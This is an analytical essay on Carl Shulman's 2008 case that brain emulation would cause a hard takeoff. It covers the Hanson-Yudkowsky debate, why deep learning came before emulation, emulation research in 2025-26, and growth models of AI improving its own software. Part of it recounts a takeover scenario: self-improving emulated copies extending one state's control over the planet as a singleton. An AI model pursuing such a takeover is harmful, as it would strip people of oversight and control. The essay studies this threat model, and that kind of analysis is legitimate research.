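# Carl Shulman's 2008 argument that brain emulation would cause a hard takeoff, in hindsight

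## Brain emulation, the 2008 debate and what Shulman claimed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that behaves as that person would. Writers in 2008 also called such a program a "bot", "em" or "upload". In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (November 2008), Carl Shulman argued that the first project able to run emulations cheaply would set them to work on the emulation software itself. He argued that this could lead to a hard takeoff, in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to something far more capable in days to months.

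Shulman made the case in a guest post on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then shared. He was replying to a post Hanson had published the same day, and he took most of his assumptions from Hanson. His argument is hard to follow without knowing those assumptions and roughly what people at the time thought it would take to build an emulation.

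### What an emulation requires

The main technical source, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), was then about a month old. It set out a roadmap for the technology and grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in May 2007, in which Hanson took part. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind those results at some suitable level of detail. Their central hypothesis was that a brain could be emulated without understanding how it thinks, given a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This was a large part of emulation's appeal. They remarked that artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far off success was, while emulation at least looked like an engineering problem with a defined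 end.

They broke the problem into three capabilities. The first is scanning. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into manageable pieces and image all of it finely enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibers, which are about 50 nanometers across. The second, which they called translation, turns the images into a model. Software has to trace every cell, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimate how strongly each one acts. This requires a good mathematical account of how each type of neuron behaves. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk for a general audience, Hanson (2012) described that account as a model of how a cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and into changes of its own state. The third capability is simulation, which requires a computer with enough memory and speed to run the model, plus a simulated body and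 surroundings, which need little computing power by comparison. Researchers still divide the field along similar lines, though Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list recording brain activity as a separate category alongside mapping brain structure and computational modeling.

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it must include. Most of the workshop's participants expected the necessary detail to fall somewhere among the three levels below. The years are when Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain, first based on the price trend for supercomputers and then on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

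| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Firing of neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages inside each cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

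A project with $1 billion to spend would get there 11 years sooner on the first trend and 19 years sooner on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore roughly concluded that if electrophysiological models are enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. These dates concern only hardware, though they thought computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the most likely constraints. They also assumed that there is some scale between the atom and the whole brain below which the details stop mattering, without which emulation would be infeasible. They noted the risk that another technology, such as artificial intelligence, might overtake emulation.

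### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog from June to December 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts and the main participants' comments in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was slang in the debate for a hard takeoff.

On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed the views he shared with Yudkowsky. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Both thought it could feasibly be achieved either by writing an intelligent program by hand, from a few big insights and many small ones, or by emulating human brains. They differed modestly over which approach would succeed first. Hanson guessed emulation, in two to six decades, and Yudkowsky guessed hand-coding. Their largest disagreement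 was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011, the question had become more general. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reported the motion as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. This version is more useful for reading Shulman because it applies to emulations as well as hand-coded programs and separates how fast the world changes from who ends up owning it.

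Human inventors have improved their tools for millennia, but their brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky argued that a program able to rewrite itself would improve the inventor too, creating a feedback loop, and that growth rates from economic history were no guide to what would follow. Hanson trusted those growth rates more and offered Douglas Engelbart as a counterexample. Engelbart, a computing pioneer whose team showed the first mouse to the public in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing, had set out to build tools that would help the team build better tools. The ideas were right and the team was skilled, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that one team rarely has enough of them.

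### Hanson's scenario

On 22 November Hanson applied the question to emulation, which he called "the AI scenario I understand best". "Emulations Go Foom" begins with investors. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage, after adjusting for speed, has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that undercuts most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Even a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might therefore be a good bet for society as a whole, but Hanson doubted that anyone in charge of a trillion dollars would believe the engineers. Once the price of a 1% chance fell below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what not to attempt.

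In Hanson's scenario, one project would eventually produce an emulation that was "clearly sane and cooperative", though it might be very expensive. (James Miller, an economist who posted his own scenario that day, pictured a first emulation that ran on billions of dollars' worth of hardware at perhaps a tenth of human speed.) Hanson thought news of a success would draw enormous investment into the race. Hanson also could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so competitors would have little to rebuild before they could copy the approach that worked. Hanson therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead of the nearest rivals. That figure was a judgment about the engineering, and Hanson offered no precedent for it.

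The leader's main task would now be to make its emulation cheaper to run. Engineers would try many shortcuts, checking each time that the mind stayed sane. Hanson expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude easily and then to find further savings difficult, with most of the gains coming from many small improvements. In comments that he and Hanson reprinted, Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would also know enough to make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably copy far more biological detail than it needed, and that the easy savings would come from removing the excess.

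Sales would begin when an emulation cost substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members were available to scan. Selling would risk leaks, but the revenue would be too large to resist. Adoption would take time, because regulators might take months or years to approve the product and workplaces would have to reorganize around it. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations or to reach much lower costs.

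After that the economy would speed up. Owners would assign fast emulations to urgent work, including improving chips and the emulations themselves, and growth would settle at a higher rate, as it had after farming and industry. In the 2012 talk Hanson suggested that an economy able to manufacture substitutes for workers might double every month or week, compared with every 15 years or so at present. But nobody in this scenario would take over the world. Without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, the leading firm would earn trillions, and a leading nation might at most dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

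### Shulman's reply

Shulman accepted much of the engineering in this story. He quoted Hanson's passages on the easy savings and the first sales, but departed from Hanson at the moment when an emulation becomes cheaper than a human worker. Hanson treated the emulation as a product at that point, while Shulman saw that the project could also use it as research staff. To cut costs further, the project needs people who know both the relevant science and how its own design works, and such people are scarce. But running another copy of an emulated engineer now costs less than hiring an outsider or collaborating with a competitor. The copy can run at high speed until it has learned whatever it lacks, and the project can then duplicate it many times. The supply of computers to run emulations then limits research, rather than the supply of human experts.

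Shulman supposed that a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people, but that with a large fraction of one nation's server farms it could run many millions of emulations at human speed. The post includes a short growth model that relates the research done so far, the hardware available and the efficiency of the software. Shulman inferred from it that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady progress into an explosion.

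*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* ends with four claims. First, when emulations first become cheaper than comparable human researchers, a human workforce of only thousands will still be making substantial progress on the software. Second, access to a significant share of the world's hardware will then give the project a workforce that is orders of magnitude larger and better on average. Third, each software improvement multiplies that workforce's output, so a large hardware base leads to an intelligence explosion, though diminishing returns may cancel the gains if the base is small. Fourth, a project could plausibly get the hardware, either because a government nationalizes it or through its own efforts.

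The four claims do not include world domination, and the post does not estimate how long the explosion would take. The conclusion about world domination comes from Shulman's comments under Hanson's post, which describe a national project whose loyal copies guard the state, improve themselves and extend their control over the rest of the planet. The result would be a singleton, a single decision-making power that no rival can challenge. This conclusion does not follow from the four claims about research alone.

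Both posts are conditional, and neither Hanson nor Shulman was forecasting that emulation would come first. Hanson wrote in the comments that the scenario "assumes whole-brain emulation without other forms of machine intelligence", and left the likelihood of that to other posts. The guess that emulation would arrive first comes from the list of 18 November, and nothing in "Emulations Go Foom" depends on it. Shulman also took emulation as given and gave no date for it, but he was less willing to leave out other machine intelligence. He asked Hanson when hand-coded AI would be developed. He imagined a researcher who could do a hundred years of study in eight hours, thinking about a hundred thousand times faster than a person, and then split into a million copies, each running at a thousand times human speed. He found it hard to believe that such a group could not write a superhuman AI within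 a month. On that view, emulations might be a short stage on the way to other machine intelligence.

AI has since come from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data rather than copying a particular brain. Which parts of Shulman's argument depended on emulation, and which needed only a researcher that runs as software?

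## Why AI from deep learning arrived before brain emulation

Around 2010, researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap, hoped that emulation would come before AI built from scratch. Both organizations were concerned with the dangers of machine intelligence, and people at both, including Shulman, broadly agreed that humanity would probably be safer if emulation came first. A singleton made up of emulated people seemed more likely to turn out well than an AI whose designers had chosen whatever was easiest to build. The researchers held this view loosely and thought further analysis might overturn it.

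Shulman was much less sure that anyone should try to speed up emulation. He thought the theory needed for safe AI might take decades of work that could not be sped up, in which case early effort would do more good there than on emulation. He also saw a risk that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation would produce powerful AI well before the first emulation, as Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had suggested.

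Salamon raised the same worry in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman whose transcript is undated. Salamon agreed with Shulman that emulations would be only a short stage on the way to AI, but thought they might still make the transition safer. If the leading country was four years ahead of its rivals and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, it would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Salamon thought that hardware would be hard to speed up, that machines could do much of the brain imaging, and that computational neuroscience, needed to interpret the images, was the most likely bottleneck. But progress on any of the three would also speed up AI modeled on the brain.

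### Who expected emulation

Sandberg told the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence, that a rough date for emulation set a time limit on AI, since emulation would arrive if AI had not. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reported an informal poll at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011. Of 32 people who answered a question about what the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble, 8 chose something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 chose a design substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 chose a wholly artificial one. With so few answers, that split is statistically indistinguishable from an even one.

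Leading AI researchers had little interest in emulation. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, and respondents could choose several. Overall, 29% chose emulation. It was chosen by 46% of the respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Deep learning came to depend on artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). All three outscored emulation, though cognitive science came top with 47.9%. The survey therefore gives no sign that the AI field as a whole ever expected emulation and then changed its mind. Those who did expect it were a smaller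 group of futurists and safety researchers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still treated brain emulation as a serious route to superintelligence alongside AI, and expected the necessary technologies very roughly at mid-century, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion of the book that year.

Hanson went further and wrote a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), about the world that emulations would create. In an interview with MIT, he described an economy in which most emulations are copies of the best few hundred humans and typically run at a thousand times human speed. Many are short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. This scenario assumed that emulation would be the first cheap form of human-level AI. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson presented it as one of many scenarios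 that could be analyzed the same way, and expected the three technologies that emulation requires within roughly a century.

Deep learning's early successes did not change Hanson's mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E had appeared, he gave a median date of about 2150 and still thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He reasoned that impressive AI demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950 without human-level AI following, and that AI still earned a very small share of the world's income. Hanson counted emulations as a kind of AI, so his 2150 date applies to them too, and it is far later than the 2008 guess of two to six decades.

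An income share measures what customers already pay for, which can lag well behind what a technology can do. Language models now do the kind of research work that Shulman's scenario assigned to emulations, while no brain emulation, even of a fly, can learn. Yudkowsky's 2008 guess of a hand-coded program was also wrong, because today's models learned their reasoning through a training procedure that engineers wrote, instead of having the reasoning itself written for them.

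### Measuring a brain and training a network

Building an emulation and training a deep network both require setting an enormous number of adjustable values. In an emulation, these values describe properties such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing and how strong a synapse is. In a deep network, they are mostly the strengths of connections between simple artificial units that don't correspond to cells in any brain. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), at 10,000 values per neuron, emulating a mouse brain would require about a trillion values, roughly as many as the largest AI models of late 2025 had, and emulating a human brain would require about a thousand times more. The number of values alone therefore cannot explain why AI developers have working models and neuroscientists do not have a working mouse emulation.

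The larger difference is where the values come from. Engineers training a language model can use any values that make the network predict text well. They start with random values, have the network predict the next word, and measure the error. Then they calculate how a small change in each value would reduce the error, and adjust all the values slightly. They repeat this over trillions of words, most of which people had already written for other purposes.

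An emulation's parameters need to match a real brain, and researchers have to get them by measuring both the activity of living neurons and the wiring of dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that datasets combining both from the same animal are extremely rare, and that many different sets of parameters can often produce the same recorded activity. To tell these apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch what changes. Nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections alone. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that models remain severely short of data, and that memory and communication between chips limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing speed does.

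The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little computing power alone would have helped. It has about 300 neurons, researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and according to Schons a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Yet no one has convincingly emulated it. The best recordings capture about half its neurons at once, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. When it crawls, its head swings too fast for the tracking software, and the share falls below a third. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main constraints. Salamon's guess that the theory for interpreting measurements would be lacking was closer, but the measurements were lacking too.

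The recording problem is far worse for larger brains. The largest optical recordings sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons assumes that a good recording would sample each neuron 200 times a second. For a human brain, that means about 17 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times today's rate. Nobody expects to record a living human brain that way, so modelers would have to infer much of its activity from dead tissue.

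Deep learning was also easier to fund through sales of intermediate products. A speech recognizer that makes fewer mistakes is immediately a better product, and its revenue helps to fund the next one. Deep learning improved through a long series of such products. A partly emulated human brain, however, cannot do part of an engineer's job. Partial brain models are useful to neuroscientists and may one day replace some drug experiments, but the market for them is small next to the market for artificial workers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on emulation.

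A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group remarked that technology nearly always improves smoothly, but that emulation might be an exception because engineers would be copying a finished design. They would have little to show until the copy worked, and then they would have a human mind. This had once made a sudden takeoff seem more plausible. Deep learning has no comparable jump, so the abrupt first step in Shulman's scenario does not necessarily apply to it.

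### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have nevertheless made progress on small brains. The neuron counts and most of the other details below come from Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of their report.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviors in a simulated body |
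| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, with checking under way | Basic whole-brain models |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for the female brain and the male central nervous system | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Parts of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter, 0.00007% of the brain | Tests of whether the hardware can cope |

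The fly is the best test so far of what a connectome can predict. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the complete wiring of a fly's brain, fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of each connection and whether that connection excites or inhibits. The resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced individual acts of feeding and grooming. But as Schons notes, the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

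In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons and about 50 million synapses to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae with 91% behavioral accuracy. It cannot form memories or learn, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses. This is a basic gap for Shulman's argument, which requires emulated engineers who can learn.

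Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model works as the animal does. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a simulated fly body to a worm's connectome. Sensory signals from the body went into the worm network, and an artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The researchers trained the artificial network by rewarding it for walking as real flies do. It learned to produce highly realistic walking, although worms have no legs and nothing can be learned from the model about either animal. Eon's model at least has a fly's wiring, but a score for realistic behavior would not distinguish it from the worm-driven fly.

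The same caution applies to a newer map of a male fly's complete brain and central nervous system, which Google, the Janelia research campus and other partners published in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, put it at over 166,000 neurons and reported that programmers soon used a model based on it to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64.

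Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, and a person may need 40 hours or more to correct the software's tracing of one, so checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to be $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

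In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, but elsewhere in the same essay estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the difference from Wellcome's estimate comes from PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts the checking work by a factor of about 80. That would reduce Wellcome's checking cost to roughly $90 million to $260 million, so Schons's higher estimate looks safer. Researchers can also now swell brain tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and label each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can trace it more easily.

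Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The margin of error for the human date is 20 to 50 years. The cost may also be optimistic, since Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, before any modeling.

Even on this schedule, Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, without the memories or personality of any individual. Shulman's project needs copies of particular engineers with known skills and loyalty, which a generic brain would not provide. The most advanced human-scale attempt so far is even further from what Shulman described. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, guessing most of the wiring from an MRI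 scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain and covered about five minutes of brain activity.

Some neuroscientists now plan to train brain models on data. A Stanford group announced in November 2026 that it would collect data for five years to train a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) noted doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

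### Whether emulation could still matter

Salamon and Shulman feared that emulation research would speed up AI. So far, AI's help to emulation research has been more visible, since AI took over much of the neuron tracing that had made connectomes so expensive. The remaining hope for emulation is that AI will take over much of the other work too, soon enough for emulated people to help control more powerful AI.

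Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process that much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how experience changes them, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. Even if AI made all the design and analysis instantaneous, these stages would probably take at least six months. A year or more seems more likely, because such work rarely succeeds on the first attempt.

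The emulation would then have to be worth running. Schons estimates that a human brain would occupy about 20,000 graphics chips even with the simplest possible model neurons. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much as an expert who earns $200. Hanson expected easy savings from removing excess detail, but Schons has already left most of it out. Further savings may exist. The harder problem is that emulations would now compete with AI as well as with human researchers. If one copy of a large AI model needs 16 chips, the same hardware could run 1,250 copies.

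Emulation therefore makes most sense for jobs that specifically require a human mind. If governments agreed to stop building stronger AI for several years, emulated people with known characters might do valuable safety work, even at a high price. But the pause would have to last longer than it takes to build them, and Salamon's thousands of years of extra thinking time would require emulations to run far faster than any brain simulation has come close to running. Schons entered the field hoping that emulation would reduce the risks from AI, but is now less certain that it will because AI is advancing so quickly.

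Trying to emulate brains could also do harm. Emulation requires knowing how neurons fire, how synapses change during learning and how brain regions work together, among other things, and researchers will not learn all of this at once. AI developers can use parts of this knowledge as they arrive, but the safety benefit of a human mind requires a nearly complete copy. Emulation research could therefore make AI more capable for years before it made anything safer, and if it stalled partway the safety benefit would never come. Projects under pressure would also be tempted to fill gaps in their data by training, as the Washington group deliberately did with its worm-driven fly. Each patch may make the system more competent but less like the person it was supposed to copy.

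It is uncertain how much harm this would do. Mapping a brain's connections reveals much less about how it learns than studying its synapses would, so connectomics is probably the safer part of the field. Neuroscience has also contributed little to recent AI compared with larger datasets and more computing power, and a few hundred emulation researchers are unlikely to change that quickly.

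## The feedback loop: researchers who improve the software they run on

Shulman's feedback loop requires researchers who run as software and spend their time improving that software. It requires very little neuroscience, so an AI system that does AI research fits the description as well as an emulated engineer does. Economists and AI researchers now study the same loop as the software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that accelerates because AI improves AI software, without more hardware.

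### Shulman's equation

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes the loop with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h × e researchers at work, and every year they add that many researcher-years to the stock:

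ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and made e depend on s, since accumulated research makes the software more efficient. He did not choose a formula for e, but a simple one is e = a·sᵖ, where a is a constant and p is the number of times efficiency doubles when s doubles once. Each doubling of s takes twice as many researcher-years as the last, but the project starts it with a workforce 2ᵖ times as large, so it takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long.

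| p | Each doubling of s takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | Growth that keeps slowing down |
| 1 | As long as the last | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | Infinite s after 3.4 times the length of the first doubling |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so if p is above 1, the formula must fail before the blow-up. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out soon, which amounts to a p that starts high and then falls.

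In the equation, h multiplies the whole right-hand side, so ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast and changes nothing else. Growth that would have slowed down over ten years slows down over one. The equation therefore does not support Shulman's claim that ten times the hardware would turn steady doubling into an explosion and that much less hardware would slow it to a crawl, which a reader in the comments had asked someone to explain in equations. Nor does it support the post's closing claim that only a large hardware base escapes diminishing returns, because a 10% improvement in efficiency makes the workforce 10% larger on any hardware base.

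For the amount of hardware to matter in the way Shulman wanted, the model must include something whose pace doesn't depend on that hardware. Rivals are the obvious candidate. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, the first doubling of s takes six months and a competitor is one year behind. When the competitor arrives, the leader's software is 1.8 times as efficient as at the start, or 9.3 times if the leader has ten times the hardware. Progress is slowing down in both cases, but the leader with more hardware has a far larger lead. Knowledge that goes out of date at a fixed yearly rate would also create a real threshold, because a small workforce might lose knowledge faster than it could replace it.

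### From thousands of people to millions of copies

More hardware does bring a large one-off gain in speed, whatever p is. In an illustrative project, 5,000 people work for 10 years to produce the first affordable emulation, a total of 50,000 researcher-years. If the project can then run 5 million emulations at human speed, they will do another 50,000 researcher-years of work in under four days, even if the software gets no more efficient.

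This assumes that the work divides perfectly among a thousand times as many researchers. If output grows only as the square root of headcount, the 5 million work about 32 times as fast as the 5,000 did, and repeating the decade's work takes about four months. That is still very fast, but a project that takes four months instead of the expected four days may be in a very different position when its rivals catch up.

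Sandberg gave the general objection in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he had just given with Shulman. He thought 10,000 people researching for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people researching for ten, because some insights depend on earlier ones and nobody can plan the next experiment before seeing the results of the last.

Unlike human teams, emulations could respond to this by thinking faster. If the hardware an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, the hardware for 5 million emulations at human speed could instead run 5,000 at a thousand times human speed. They would do ten years of thinking in under four days, without reordering the work or enlarging the team. Some of their experiments would speed up too. For example, checking that a modified emulation stays sane for a month of its own time would take about 43 minutes. But scanning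 brain tissue would take as long as ever, and the time chips need to exchange signals limits how fast any single mind can run. No human-scale brain simulation has yet reached even normal speed, so for emulations this response depends on hardware that nobody has built.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden imagined an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its hardware stays the same. Using a simple growth model, they estimated that having 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having researchers who think 30 times as fast would make it 5.5 times as fast. Speed helps more because fast thinkers do not duplicate each other's work, but they still have to share the same computers for their experiments.

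### Early and late arrivals

The 2010 talk was about how much spare hardware there would be when human-level AI arrived. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common argument that cheap computing power would bring human-level AI before 2060. The doubtful step in that argument is the assumption that good hardware leads to good software. Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

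If hardware is the main obstacle, AI arrives early, as soon as somebody can afford a computer big enough to run it. That first AI takes up nearly all its makers' computing power, so they cannot run many copies, and the intelligence explosion at first goes no faster than hardware improves. If software is the main obstacle, AI arrives late, after computers have become much more powerful than one mind needs. This creates a hardware overhang, in which the makers can run a great many copies, or very fast ones, as soon as they succeed. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that the explosion would be fairly gradual if AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late. Sandberg added that emulation could also produce an overhang if neuroscience delayed it for long enough.

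Deep learning fits neither case neatly. Developers needed very large computers, as in the early scenario, but mostly for training. Running one copy of a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that power, so a company that has just trained a model already has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) that its computers could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models produced on research tasks of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. If it is right, Shulman's 2008 guess of "many millions" of copies holds up well, and the overhang came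 without the long wait that Shulman and Sandberg thought it would require.

### The loop restated for AI

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman to explain the feedback loop again, this time for AI. Shulman now had data from a group of economists. Over the period they studied, the computing power a dollar could buy rose a million-fold, while the labor needed to keep chips improving rose 18-fold. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold gain is about 4.2, so each doubling of labor went with nearly five doublings of computing power. If AI running on those chips had been doing the research, one of those doublings would have offset its growing difficulty, and the rest could have sped it up.

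These figures are about hardware, but Shulman thought software mattered more for an intelligence explosion. Better software can run immediately on all existing chips, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. For software, he could say only that efficiency seemed to double in less than a year, while the research workforce seemed to take several years to double. He also warned that other inputs could become the bottleneck if the research needed them.

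Shulman also changed his account of when the loop starts. In his 2008 argument, it began when an emulation became cheaper than a comparable human researcher. In 2023 he said it would begin well before AI matched people at everything, roughly when AI made human researchers 50% to 100% more productive and so cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from, say, eight months to four. Developers can make up for a model's weaknesses by calling it thousands of times, taking a majority vote among its answers or having it write its own practice problems. Shulman thought the intelligence explosion would be far advanced by the time AI had no weaknesses left compared with people. This changes the argument, because an AI researcher, unlike a brain emulation, can do useful work before it is complete.

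### How strong is the feedback?

Current work usually starts from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵝ · Eᶫ, with λ as the exponent of E

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ describes how well the work divides among researchers, and β describes how much harder it gets to find improvements as the software improves. The returns to software research, r, are λ/β. On fixed hardware with fully automated research, E rises in proportion to A, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

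When work divides perfectly, λ is 1 and the equation makes Aᵝ grow linearly with total researcher-years, s. A then grows as s to the power 1/β, so r and the p in Shulman's model both equal 1/β. When work divides imperfectly, the threshold is still r = 1, but researcher-years no longer measure useful effort and acceleration above the threshold is slower.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how often software efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has doubled. The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (late October 2026), which also lists earlier estimates. The ranges below come from different methods and are only roughly comparable.

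| Basis of the estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, adjusted by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cost of running and training AI, by Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All of these are well below the nearly five for chips, and four of the five ranges include 1. The margin in Tadepalli's estimate is narrow, since efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. Forethought's estimate depends heavily on judgment. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4 from computer vision, raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, and then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because hardware would no longer be growing and software would be closer to its limits.

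Tadepalli also separates efficiency from capability, which r usually combines. Efficiency determines how many automated researchers a given amount of hardware supplies. Capability determines the share of research tasks they can do, and if it grows too slowly, the tasks left to people slow overall progress. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and both conditions hold in 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. An emulated engineer could do every task the original engineer could, so Shulman's 2008 scenario meets the capability condition by assumption. The efficiency condition, which is closer to the threshold for AI, would have been just as uncertain for emulations.

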